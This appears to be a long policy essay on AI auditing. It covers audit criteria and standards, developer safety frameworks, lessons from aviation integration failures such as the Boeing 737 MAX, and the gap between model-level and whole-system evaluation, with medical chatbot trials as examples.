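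California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, became very similar after amendments and takes effect in January 2027.

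These state laws make a developer's promises enforceable, so any breach an auditor found would matter legally. However, the laws set few requirements for how strict those promises must be.

Of the candidate standards, AIUC-1 is the most like a commercial product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It covers areas such as security, safety and reliability, and certification requires an outside audit and repeated attempts to make the agent misbehave. The company revises the standard every quarter. It has an obvious interest in selling certificates, but it should also expect to pay more insurance claims if it certifies dangerous agents. Because a private company controls the standard, an auditor working under ISAE 3000 would have to examine its suitability more closely than a law's.

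| Document | What an auditor could check | Must an outsider check it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | Yes, for a certificate | Voluntary, in use |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for high-risk systems | Often not | Harmonised, but the legal duties start in December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | How a developer assesses and reduces the gravest risks | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Voluntary, in use |
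| SB 53 | Whether a developer follows its own framework | No | In force |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AIUC-1 | Whether an AI agent meets the standard's requirements | Yes | Voluntary, in use |

Audit criteria for AI do exist, so the complaint that there is no standard at all is out of date. But most of them concern the company's procedures, and those that apply to frontier models leave the hardest judgement, how much risk is too much, to the developer.

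### Can a developer's safety framework serve as audit criteria?

SB 53 and the EU code both rely on safety frameworks, so this section tests one, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, against the five characteristics. OpenAI published it in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The framework names dangerous abilities a model might acquire, defines thresholds for each, and sets out the safeguards OpenAI must have in place once a model reaches them.

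The framework is clearly relevant. Regulators and the public want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the framework tracks this ability among others. Its outline is also fairly easy to understand.

Completeness is more doubtful. According to Manheim and colleagues, the first version covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting on their own. The 2025 version no longer tracked persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. A reader worried about political manipulation would therefore learn little from an audit against this version. ISAE 3000 partly remedies this by allowing an auditor to examine only the aspects that have suitable criteria, provided the auditor does not present the report as covering the rest.

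Reliability is worse. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Two competent auditors could study the same company for a month and disagree about whether its model had reached that threshold. Even a numerical threshold can leave room for argument unless the framework defines exactly what to measure and how, as METR's criticism of how Anthropic reported the speed-up of its research illustrates.

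Neutrality is the most serious difficulty, because the company under audit wrote the criteria. This does not automatically disqualify them. ICAEW lists internally developed codes of conduct among possible criteria, and ISAE 3000 requires criteria to produce an unbiased result, whoever wrote them. But under ISAE 3000, auditors should also consider who selected the criteria and how much room there is for bias in applying them. The standard also treats an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria. The public and regulators are among the likely users of an AI safety audit, and OpenAI did not need their consent to set the criteria.

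Manheim and colleagues think AI developers should not choose the standards for their own audits, just as it would be unacceptable for a business to choose the standards for its own financial audit. They also object that when a model reached a high level of risk under OpenAI's first framework, the company could add safeguards until it could argue that the risk was below a threshold it had set itself. But developers should add safeguards to risky models, provided someone else checks whether they work. A better reason for concern is that OpenAI can change the threshold. The framework's 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce this publicly, but it would make the decision itself.

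An auditor could still answer the narrow question of whether OpenAI did what its published framework required before releasing this model. The answer would be worth knowing, particularly where a breach is illegal. But the auditor could not conclude from OpenAI's compliance that the model is acceptably safe without also judging the framework.

Audits that hold developers to their own promises could reward weak promises. A developer that promises to test for one danger will pass more easily than a developer that promises to test for ten. If the law punishes broken promises but doesn't require demanding ones, a cautious company lawyer may recommend promising less. Competition for customers and scrutiny from critics encourage stronger promises, but relying on them alone would be unwise.

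### Why better criteria are hard to write

AI changes faster than most things that have standards. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which in under a year moved to a more powerful model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images. A thorough standard for the first version would have left out much of what the later version could do.

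People also find new uses for models that have not changed. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, software that used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, OpenAI had not predicted in its evaluations of GPT-3.5 that people would build agents from it. Evaluators now routinely test models as agents, which has largely fixed this omission, but a list of required tests based on the earlier evaluations would probably have left agents out.

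Measurement is another problem. Verma and colleagues observe that financial auditing has settled tools and metrics, while AI has no standard measure for something as basic as the quality of a dataset. A standard could get around this by naming a benchmark and a pass mark, such as 90% on a particular test of refusing dangerous requests. This criterion would be reliable, because every auditor would get roughly the same result, but it would be irrelevant if the test did not predict how the model behaves with real users.

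Publishing the test can also spoil it, because a model trained on the questions may learn to pass without becoming any safer. Manheim and colleagues warn that training on similar questions could have the same effect. Yet ISAE 3000 requires the criteria to be available to the report's users. The best compromise is probably to publish what the test measures, how the auditor scores it and what counts as a pass, but to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, as schools have long done with examinations.

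Even a good measure does not determine what result should count as a pass. Experts could agree on the probability that a model would help a novice make a weapon and still disagree about whether the benefits of releasing the model justified the risk. Setting the pass mark is a political decision as much as a technical one, and lawmakers sometimes avoid it. New York City required employers to publish a ratio of selection rates for hiring tools but did not set a pass mark.

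Manheim and colleagues argue that if reducing a model's bias costs money, setting a maximum permitted level puts pressure on developers to get as close to it as possible. This is a reasonable worry about developers that would otherwise have stayed further below the limit, but the limit still reduces bias in models from developers that would have exceeded it.

### Fixed criteria or a standing board?

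Manheim and colleagues conclude that the current approach to writing AI audit standards is "actively harmful". In their view, many groups are producing inconsistent standards that will soon be obsolete, and nobody has the authority to withdraw the old ones. Companies can then choose whichever standard is most convenient and advertise that they meet it.

One proposal is an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body that would keep audit methods and standards up to date. Regulators, auditors, developers and people affected by AI would take part. The board would rely mainly on general principles, such as transparency about training, backed by some minimum rules. Working groups would adapt these to fields such as medicine and law enforcement. When a new case came up, the board would issue guidance without waiting to rewrite the standard. The Financial Accounting Standards Board issues such guidance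 for accountants, and the US workplace safety regulator does something similar in letters that explain how its rules apply.

Some of their proposals concern the auditor's conduct. Any confidentiality agreement between an auditor and a developer should be public, so that readers know what the auditor isn't allowed to tell them. Auditors should also report a serious safety failure even if the developer fixed it during the audit. The failure is still evidence about how the developer works, just as a company's lie to its financial auditor about one figure is a reason to trust its other figures less.

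Lam and colleagues argue that every audit should use standardised, public criteria precise enough for the auditor to decide clearly whether the auditee meets each one. At present, auditors mostly have to devise their own procedures, so audit quality varies and auditors risk legal liability for giving false assurance. Fixed criteria would make results easier to compare and show readers what a pass means. If outsiders cannot see how an auditor reached a result, they have to trust the auditor, and may soon want the auditor to be audited too.

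The two papers disagree less than their language suggests. Criteria have to stay fixed during an audit so that the auditee knows what it has to meet and the auditor can't adjust the requirements to fit the result. They can change between audits. For example, a company closes its books under fixed accounting standards, even though the FASB may be revising them for the following year. Manheim and colleagues show that standards can do harm when nobody maintains them. Their evidence comes mostly from analogies with other industries, and they do not document an AI audit in which a fixed standard made things worse.

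They also exaggerate in saying that standards bodies do not exist. The joint ISO and IEC committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42006 is a standing body, and so are the European standards bodies. But these bodies are slow. ISO took eight years to replace the 2018 edition of its general guide to auditing, and the first harmonised standard under the AI Act was ready only three weeks before the Act's original deadline. The quarterly revisions of AIUC-1 show that a small private body can move much faster.

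However, if the criteria change every quarter, a certificate issued in January may mean something different from one issued in October, and a customer has to check which version applied. Fast revision also leaves less time for consultation. Manheim and colleagues want affected communities to take part in setting standards, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission how inclusive its process was. Broad participation is sensible, but it would tend to slow a board down. A board could limit this conflict by consulting widely on the principles and the acceptable level of risk, which should not need to change every few months, and letting a smaller technical group update the tests.

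General principles adapt better to new products than detailed rules do, and Manheim and colleagues cite accounting research as evidence that they also lead to better audits. But they have a similar drawback. A principle such as "be transparent about training" would be too vague to pass ICAEW's test, because two developers could disclose very different amounts and both claim to comply. The board would have to issue guidance that narrows the range of acceptable answers. After a few years, its principles would probably come with a large body of rules, as accounting standards do.

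Who would run the board also matters. Manheim and colleagues imagine it being run by people who build auditing systems and perform audits, with cooperation from regulators and industry. These people know the work best, but they would be writing rules for themselves and their clients. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board alone would not prevent regulated companies from gaining control of the rules. FASB members serve full time and must cut their ties with former employers, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. An AI board could adopt the same rule if it could pay enough to attract people whom developers also want to hire.

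## Why must a system-level risk be tested on the whole system?

An independent auditor with precise criteria can still test the wrong thing. Suppose the hiring tool ranks applications fairly when an auditor gives it clean text, but the employer's website scrambles any two-column CV before the tool receives it. An auditor who tests only the tool will correctly pass it. The fault lies in the connection between the website and the tool, so a test must include both to reveal it.

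This is why the third condition requires evidence from the level where the fault can occur. To find out whether pilots can land safely after a sensor fails, a tester needs a pilot, a cockpit and a failed sensor. To find out whether a bolt is strong enough, a tester should test the bolt on its own rather than fly the whole aircraft.

Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020) collected accidents of this kind for the FAA in *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*. Typically, something produced a wrong signal, and the parts that received it behaved as specified.

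An Airbus A320 that landed at Ibiza in 1998 had two brake computers, each with two channels that checked each other. The pilots set the strength of automatic braking with a spring-loaded button. They happened to press it for a length of time that made one channel in each computer register the press one cycle later than the other. Both computers detected the disagreement and shut down, as designed. The pilots then had only the brake pedals, but a frozen mixture of water and detergent had jammed the valve that the backup braking needed. The aircraft overran the runway, though nobody died. Testing one channel with one press of the button would have found nothing wrong.

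### How aircraft makers match tests to requirements

The FAA's system safety regulation, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires more severe failures to be less likely. Under the usual guidance, a minor failure may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Manufacturers generally meet the regulation by following ARP4754B, the engineering association SAE's guide to developing aircraft and their systems. Davis and colleagues cite it as one of the standards behind integration audits that are mandatory for all aircraft. The guide is only a recommended practice, and a manufacturer can propose another way to satisfy the FAA.

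Under the guide, engineers start with what the aircraft must do, such as stop on the runway. They ask what would happen if that function failed or operated at the wrong moment, and classify the effect. They then divide the function among systems, such as the wheel brakes and the thrust reversers, and each system's share among items, such as a valve or a computer program. Each item's requirements include how rigorously to develop it, so engineers check a program that could contribute to a catastrophe much more closely than one that dims the cabin lights.

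Verification proceeds back up through the same levels. *Automated Integration Testing for Avionics Systems* describes the conventional approach. Engineers first test each software module against its detailed design. They then test the combined software against broader software requirements, first alone and then on its hardware. Next, they test the connected systems against the system requirements, and finally the manufacturer tests the aircraft. Passing the tests at one level justifies moving to the next, but doesn't replace the tests there.

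Pretschner and Gregor, in *Understanding Integration Testing*, use some simple logic that explains why even perfect component tests are not enough. Suppose designers divide a system's specification *S* into specifications *S*₁ to *S*ₙ for its components, and programmers build the components *I*₁ to *I*ₙ. A component test checks whether each *I* satisfies its own *S*. If every component passes, the system can still fail for two reasons:

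- The designers divided the work badly, so that components that satisfy *S*₁ to *S*ₙ do not together satisfy *S*.
- The connection between components does not work as the design assumed, for example because a message arrives late.

Designers may specify the whole system and each component, but they almost never specify what four components out of ten should do together. A tester who connects those four therefore usually has no specification to check the results against. Pretschner and Gregor suggest using a list of faults that often appear when engineers connect components, as a "negative specification" of what must not happen.

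### Four integration faults

Winter's 2020 paper on aerospace testing, one of the two sources for the three conditions, lists four kinds of problem: poor sequencing, inadequate fail-safe margins, improper signalling and unanticipated outputs from unknown inputs. Wilkinson and colleagues did not sort the accidents they describe into these categories, and some would fit more than one, but their cases include a good example of each.

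Poor sequencing means that control passes between parts at the wrong time or in the wrong state. In 2006, the pilot of a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft on border patrol in Arizona, transferred control to a second console after his own locked up. The camera operator normally used the second console, and its lever was in the position that shuts off the fuel, so the engine stopped and the aircraft crashed. Accident investigators blamed the pilot for skipping the checklist step that required him to match the levers first. Wilkinson and colleagues also blame a design that allowed the transfer with the levers mismatched.

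In 2001 an accelerometer failed on a Malaysian Boeing 777, and the computer that used it correctly excluded its data. Nobody repaired it, because the computer had spare sensors and did not send the crew a maintenance message, so the loss of the aircraft's fail-safe margin went unnoticed for four years. In 2005 a second accelerometer failed near Perth. An error in a software update then let the computer use the first accelerometer's bad data again, and the aircraft pitched up and slowed from 270 to 158 knots before the crew regained control. Engineers had tested the update with a sensor stuck at zero, but not with one stuck at an extreme value.

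When a system does not signal a fault properly, people are left unaware of a problem they could have dealt with. On a Virgin Atlantic flight to London in 2005, one engine of an Airbus A340 lost power and another began to, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfers between tanks could no longer send commands. A separate warning computer had data showing that fuel was low but did not use it to warn the crew, because it registered at least one fuel computer as still working. The crew opened the valves by hand and landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

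The last fault is an unsafe response to an input nobody planned for. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent the flight controls brief, false spikes in the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The designers had not considered frequent spikes, and the aircraft abruptly pitched down, sending 53 people to hospital.

NASA's *Engineering the System and Technical Integration* attributes about 80% of the problems in aerospace systems to breakdowns in technical integration or systems engineering. The figure is rough, and systems engineering covers much more than the connections between parts, but the figure suggests that these accidents are not isolated cases.

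### When safeguards share a cause

Redundancy works well only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses, and an accident happens only if all three fail at once. In one version of the system, the failures are independent, while in the other, a shared cause, such as a dip in the power supply, disables all three once in 100,000 uses.

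| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard, tested alone, fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All three fail together | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

If the failures were independent, the chance of all three safeguards failing would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. The shared cause makes a joint failure about 10,000 times more likely. Yet testing each safeguard alone would give the same result whether or not the failures were independent, because the shared cause accounts for only one in 100 of each safeguard's failures. An engineer who traced one of those failures to the power supply would still need to discover that the other two safeguards used the same supply.

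Running the whole system for longer is a slow way to find joint failures, because a tester would need about 300,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing one. It is usually quicker to look for a shared cause that could make the safeguards fail together, trigger it deliberately, and see whether they do.

A shared cause contributed to the loss of an XL Airways A320 off the French coast in 2008. Before the flight, workers cleaning the aircraft forced water into two of its three angle-of-attack sensors. The water froze in flight and held both at the same angle. Two sensors that agree look trustworthy, and in a majority-vote system they would outvote the one that works. The crew then slowed the aircraft for a planned check, stalled and could not recover.

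### The function that changed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes involved most of these faults, and two official investigations examined how the aircraft gained approval. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They read Boeing's certification documents but had only preliminary accident reports. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation that gathered about 600,000 pages of records.

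The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their different position also changed how it handled. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS acted on the reading of a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.

The House Committee's account of the crashes draws on the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air aircraft. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. An extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain later reported several warnings but did not mention using the switches. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20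 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight triggered MCAS four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA (2021) put MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands first in its list of the safety issues it had reviewed before letting the MAX fly again.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to those conditions. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version with more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House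 Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Boeing's safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing's engineers did not revise the assessment because they had decided that high speed was the critical case.

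### What Boeing assessed in isolation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. The analysis was scattered across several documents, some of which Boeing had reused from the previous 737 without enough checking. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, the earlier edition of the SAE guide, but applied it only to the parts of the aircraft it had changed.

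FAA rules encouraged this approach. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, it has to reassess the changes and whatever they affect. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require Boeing to reassess them, even though they affected MCAS. The reviewers recommended requiring manufacturers to examine "areas affecting a change" as well.

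Boeing also analysed combinations of failures, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it considered only the worst one, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed this combination as catastrophic, the most severe rating, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed that MCAS had made a much more likely failure, false readings from one sensor, far more dangerous.

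Boeing's probability figures for MCAS had a similar weakness. Boeing classed one MCAS failure as hazardous, so it was allowed to happen at most once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. MCAS itself could then fail about once in 10,000 flight hours. The reviewers objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

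### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing relied on pilots as the main protection against a false activation of MCAS. It assumed they would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so by then MCAS would have moved it only slightly more than one degree. Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would restore the stabiliser's position after each.

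The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it, and a NASA experiment with airline pilots had found much longer response times even for events the pilots expected. A false sensor reading could also set off other warnings that might distract the crew from the moving stabiliser. Boeing did not adequately consider this, and no one designed a test of how pilots would cope with MCAS in particular.

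Boeing nonetheless had a warning from a 2012 flight simulator test that combined pilot, cockpit and fault. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the result, although the rules did not require it to.

### What Boeing certified on the FAA's behalf

Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees decide on its behalf whether the manufacturer's designs comply with the rules. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the plans for certifying the MAX, and more as the project went on. (Brundage and colleagues' figure of 96% is for parts, not plans.) The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, but later delegated those too.

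Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. Some of them had little certification experience.

The House Committee reports that at a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed. Another asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Boeing did not resolve these concerns, and the employee who raised the 2016 concerns did not pass them on to the FAA. Four representatives knew about the ten-second test result. The committee acknowledges that not telling the FAA did not always break its rules.

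### Failures of testing and failures of independence

Several of the mistakes made with the Boeing 737 MAX could have happened even with a fully independent regulator, although people often, and fairly, cite the case as a lesson about regulators that trust companies too much.

| What went wrong | Failure of system-level testing? | Failure of independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody assessed MCAS as a complete function | Yes | Partly: the FAA delegated the documents that might have revealed this |
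| The rules left out the unchanged sensors | Yes | No |
| Boeing and the FAA relied on a four-second response | Yes | No: the figure came from the FAA |
| Boeing did not update its assessment after the redesign | Yes | Partly: the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it |
| Boeing's representatives did not report the ten-second response | No: the test had found the danger | Yes |
| A representative agreed to play down MCAS as a new function | No | Yes |

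The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. FAA engineers might have asked why Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way and found that it could overpower the pilots' other controls. This is plausible, but they would have started from an out-of-date assessment and the FAA's own guidance on response times. If they had asked only whether Boeing followed the rules, they might well have approved the aircraft anyway, since the reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules on modified aircraft.

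The simulator result is the clearest sign that an audit needs both system-level testing and independence. A system-level test revealed the danger six years before the first crash, but the people who knew the result worked for the company that wanted approval.

### What US law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which told the FAA to require a safety assessment of every significant change to an approved airliner design. The assessment must consider how failures affect the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must update it after further significant changes. In 2024 the FAA revised its general regulation on system safety, more than two decades after an advisory group recommended changes.

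Other provisions deal with independence. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the review of a safety assessment. It must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and a manager who interferes with their work breaks the law. The FAA still delegates work, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review had not opposed, because most aviation authorities delegate some work and the FAA could not easily replace 1,500 people who do it.

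After a two-year grace period, the act also barred the FAA from approving new airliners without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The FAA had let Boeing leave such a system out of the MAX, partly because of the cost. In December 2022, just before the deadline, Congress exempted the two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, provided Boeing added other safety features.

### The limits of whole-system tests

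Whole-system tests are expensive, so companies are tempted to cut them. Boeing removed 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to the electronics have broken anything, to cut costs on the MAX in 2012. The House Committee reports that Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on the engineering simulator. Software developers often run many component tests, fewer integration tests and as few tests of the complete product as they can.

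Tests of the whole system also tend to come late, because the parts have to be built first. By then, a design mistake may be years old and expensive to correct. *Research Review 2020* (2020), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes an attempt to find such mistakes sooner by connecting models of the parts before they are built.

No test programme can cover every state of a complicated system. Thirty on-off switches have more than a billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software* recommends a method that uses simulated flights to find the rare situations in which software fails, including failures that arise only when components interact. But a simulation can reveal only what its builders included. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried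 Boeing's engineering simulator, the wheel for moving the stabiliser by hand did not reproduce the force a pilot would need in the real aircraft.

If a complete system fails a test, the cause could be in any part or connection. After the Virgin Atlantic flight, engineers tested the two fuel computers on the ground and in the air, and could not reproduce the fault. A failed component test usually leads much more directly to something an engineer can repair. If engineers had tested the 777's updated software with a sensor stuck at an extreme value, they might have found the error without flying the aircraft.

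Component tests are also necessary because nobody can measure the rarest failures directly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often they would fail together. The result can be wrong by a factor of thousands if the calculation leaves out a shared cause of failure. Engineers therefore also have to look for such causes in the complete aircraft, with its crew.

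## Do AI audits test the whole system or only the model?

AI researchers have far more ways to measure a model than to measure the system around it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures proposed for checking whether AI follows ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. They found that 57.3% of the measures target the model. Davis and colleagues report that only about 3% target the full system.

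Rismani and colleagues searched two computing databases for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, then followed up citations and experts' suggestions. They kept 257 peer-reviewed papers that proposed a measure for AI other than robots. For each measure, they recorded which part or parts of the system it examined. Some measures examine several parts, so the percentages for the parts add up to more than 100%.

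| Part measured | Share of measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% | 453 |
| Output | 42.6% | 337 |
| User's interaction with the output | 25.4% | 201 |
| Data or other input | 16.2% | 128 |
| Full system | About 3% | Roughly 20 to 25 |

An auditor could use only some of the full-system measures in the last row, because 15 of them concern sustainability, such as how much energy the system consumes. Perhaps ten others could help show whether a complete system harms its users.

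A quarter of the measures involve users, but many of these record opinions, such as how much people trust the output, and people can trust a tool that is wrong. Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced.

The study counts what researchers proposed, not what auditors use. It also isn't independent support for the 2026 review of AI audits, because two of the review's three authors also worked on the study. But Brundage and colleagues similarly concluded at the end of 2025 that most outside assessments of frontier AI examined technical systems, often just the models, and that few examined safeguards elsewhere in the product. The 2026 review can't show how common system-level audits are, because it excluded audits that looked only at a model.

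### Three places where a hospital's AI can fail

Davis and colleagues sort the connections an auditor should examine into three "integration sites": between the components of one AI system, between the system and its surroundings, and between two or more AI systems. If a hospital uses an AI tool to predict which emergency patients are likely to get worse, for example, the auditor would examine how the tool's components connect to each other, to the hospital around them, and to any other AI systems.

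The tool needs data from the hospital's records. If an older monitor stores temperatures in Fahrenheit and the tool expects Celsius, the model will make bad predictions from accurate measurements, even though its score on a clean set of test records will not change. This is a fault between components, and engineers can often trace it from the input to the wrong output.

Now suppose the predictions are accurate, but the warnings appear on a screen that nurses rarely open, or the nurses have seen so many false alarms that they ignore the real ones. The fault is then in how the system and its surroundings interact, which is harder to trace because people adapt to the tool. Nurses who ignore warnings in March may be following a habit they formed for good reason in January.

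Later, the hospital buys a language model from another company to summarise patients' notes, and the prediction tool starts reading the summaries instead of the full notes. One patient comes in with a cough, so the summary leaves out their blood-thinning drug. A doctor might call the summary good, and the prediction tool might work well on complete notes, but the two together miss that the patient is at risk of bleeding.

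| Connection | What an auditor would test | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between components | Send known records through the real connection and check what reaches the model | The tool's developer and the hospital's IT staff |
| Between system and surroundings | Observe real or simulated shifts and check whether warnings lead to faster care | The hospital, including its nurses and patients |
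| Between AI systems | Run the same patients with full notes and with summaries, then compare the predictions | The language model's supplier, the tool's developer and the hospital, each in part |

In the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed, developers often helped examine components, while doctors, other experts and users mostly examined systems in their surroundings. None of the audits that examined connections between AI systems checked for completeness, meaning whether the process contained everything it needed. The reviewers think the auditors probably lacked the access to check this. In the hospital, an auditor would have to check for completeness to notice the missing drug.

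### When the model does well and its users do not

The best evidence on how much a model's surroundings matter comes from a randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults one or two written scenarios each about a person with symptoms. Participants had to choose a service, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name any medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

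Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. They collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions, with no user involved.

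| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right service | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

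When tested alone, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People who used them were no better than the control group at choosing a service, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. An auditor who had tested only the models would have expected the chatbots to help a great deal.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of what the model needed. Users also struggled to pick out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and the conditions users finally listed were correct only slightly more often.

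The models added to the confusion by giving inconsistent advice. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the underlying problem a "preformulation gap". In a written test case, somebody has already decided which facts matter and put them in order. Doctors normally do this by questioning the patient, and it is a large part of diagnosis, so a test that supplies the facts skips most of that work. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

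The trial's participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better, or panic and describe them worse. The models date from 2024, and participants used them as general chatbots rather than as products designed for patients. Because of these limits, the trial doesn't show that today's medical chatbots fail, but it does show that a model's score alone can be a very poor guide to what its users will achieve. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will close this gap.

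### What newer studies find

Newer models still have some of the same weaknesses. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models could identify what a patient should do next. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses did so, even after the researchers had prompted the models for the task. *PSEBench* (2026) tested how models sort reports of patient safety events. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both reached accurate verdicts, but GPT-5 almost never passed ambiguous cases on for review.

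Products can fail too. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the service on 60 written cases under varying conditions, producing 960 responses. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Its advice on borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case described friends or family playing down the symptoms.

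A system that fails a written test may do better in ordinary use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a partial repeat of such a test on newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers sent some messages as a patient might write them, without multiple-choice options or test instructions, and found that the measured failures depended on the format as well as the model. An unrealistic test can make a system look worse or better than it is.

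The system built around a model can affect the quality of its results, even when the model stays the same. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) describes 802 US adults who prepared for medical appointments with one of two assistants. Both assistants used the same language model, but one was a plain chatbot and the other followed a structured process to gather the patient's history and build a list of questions for the doctor. Both patients and clinicians rated the structured assistant higher, without knowing which one they were judging. A test of the model alone would not have detected this difference.

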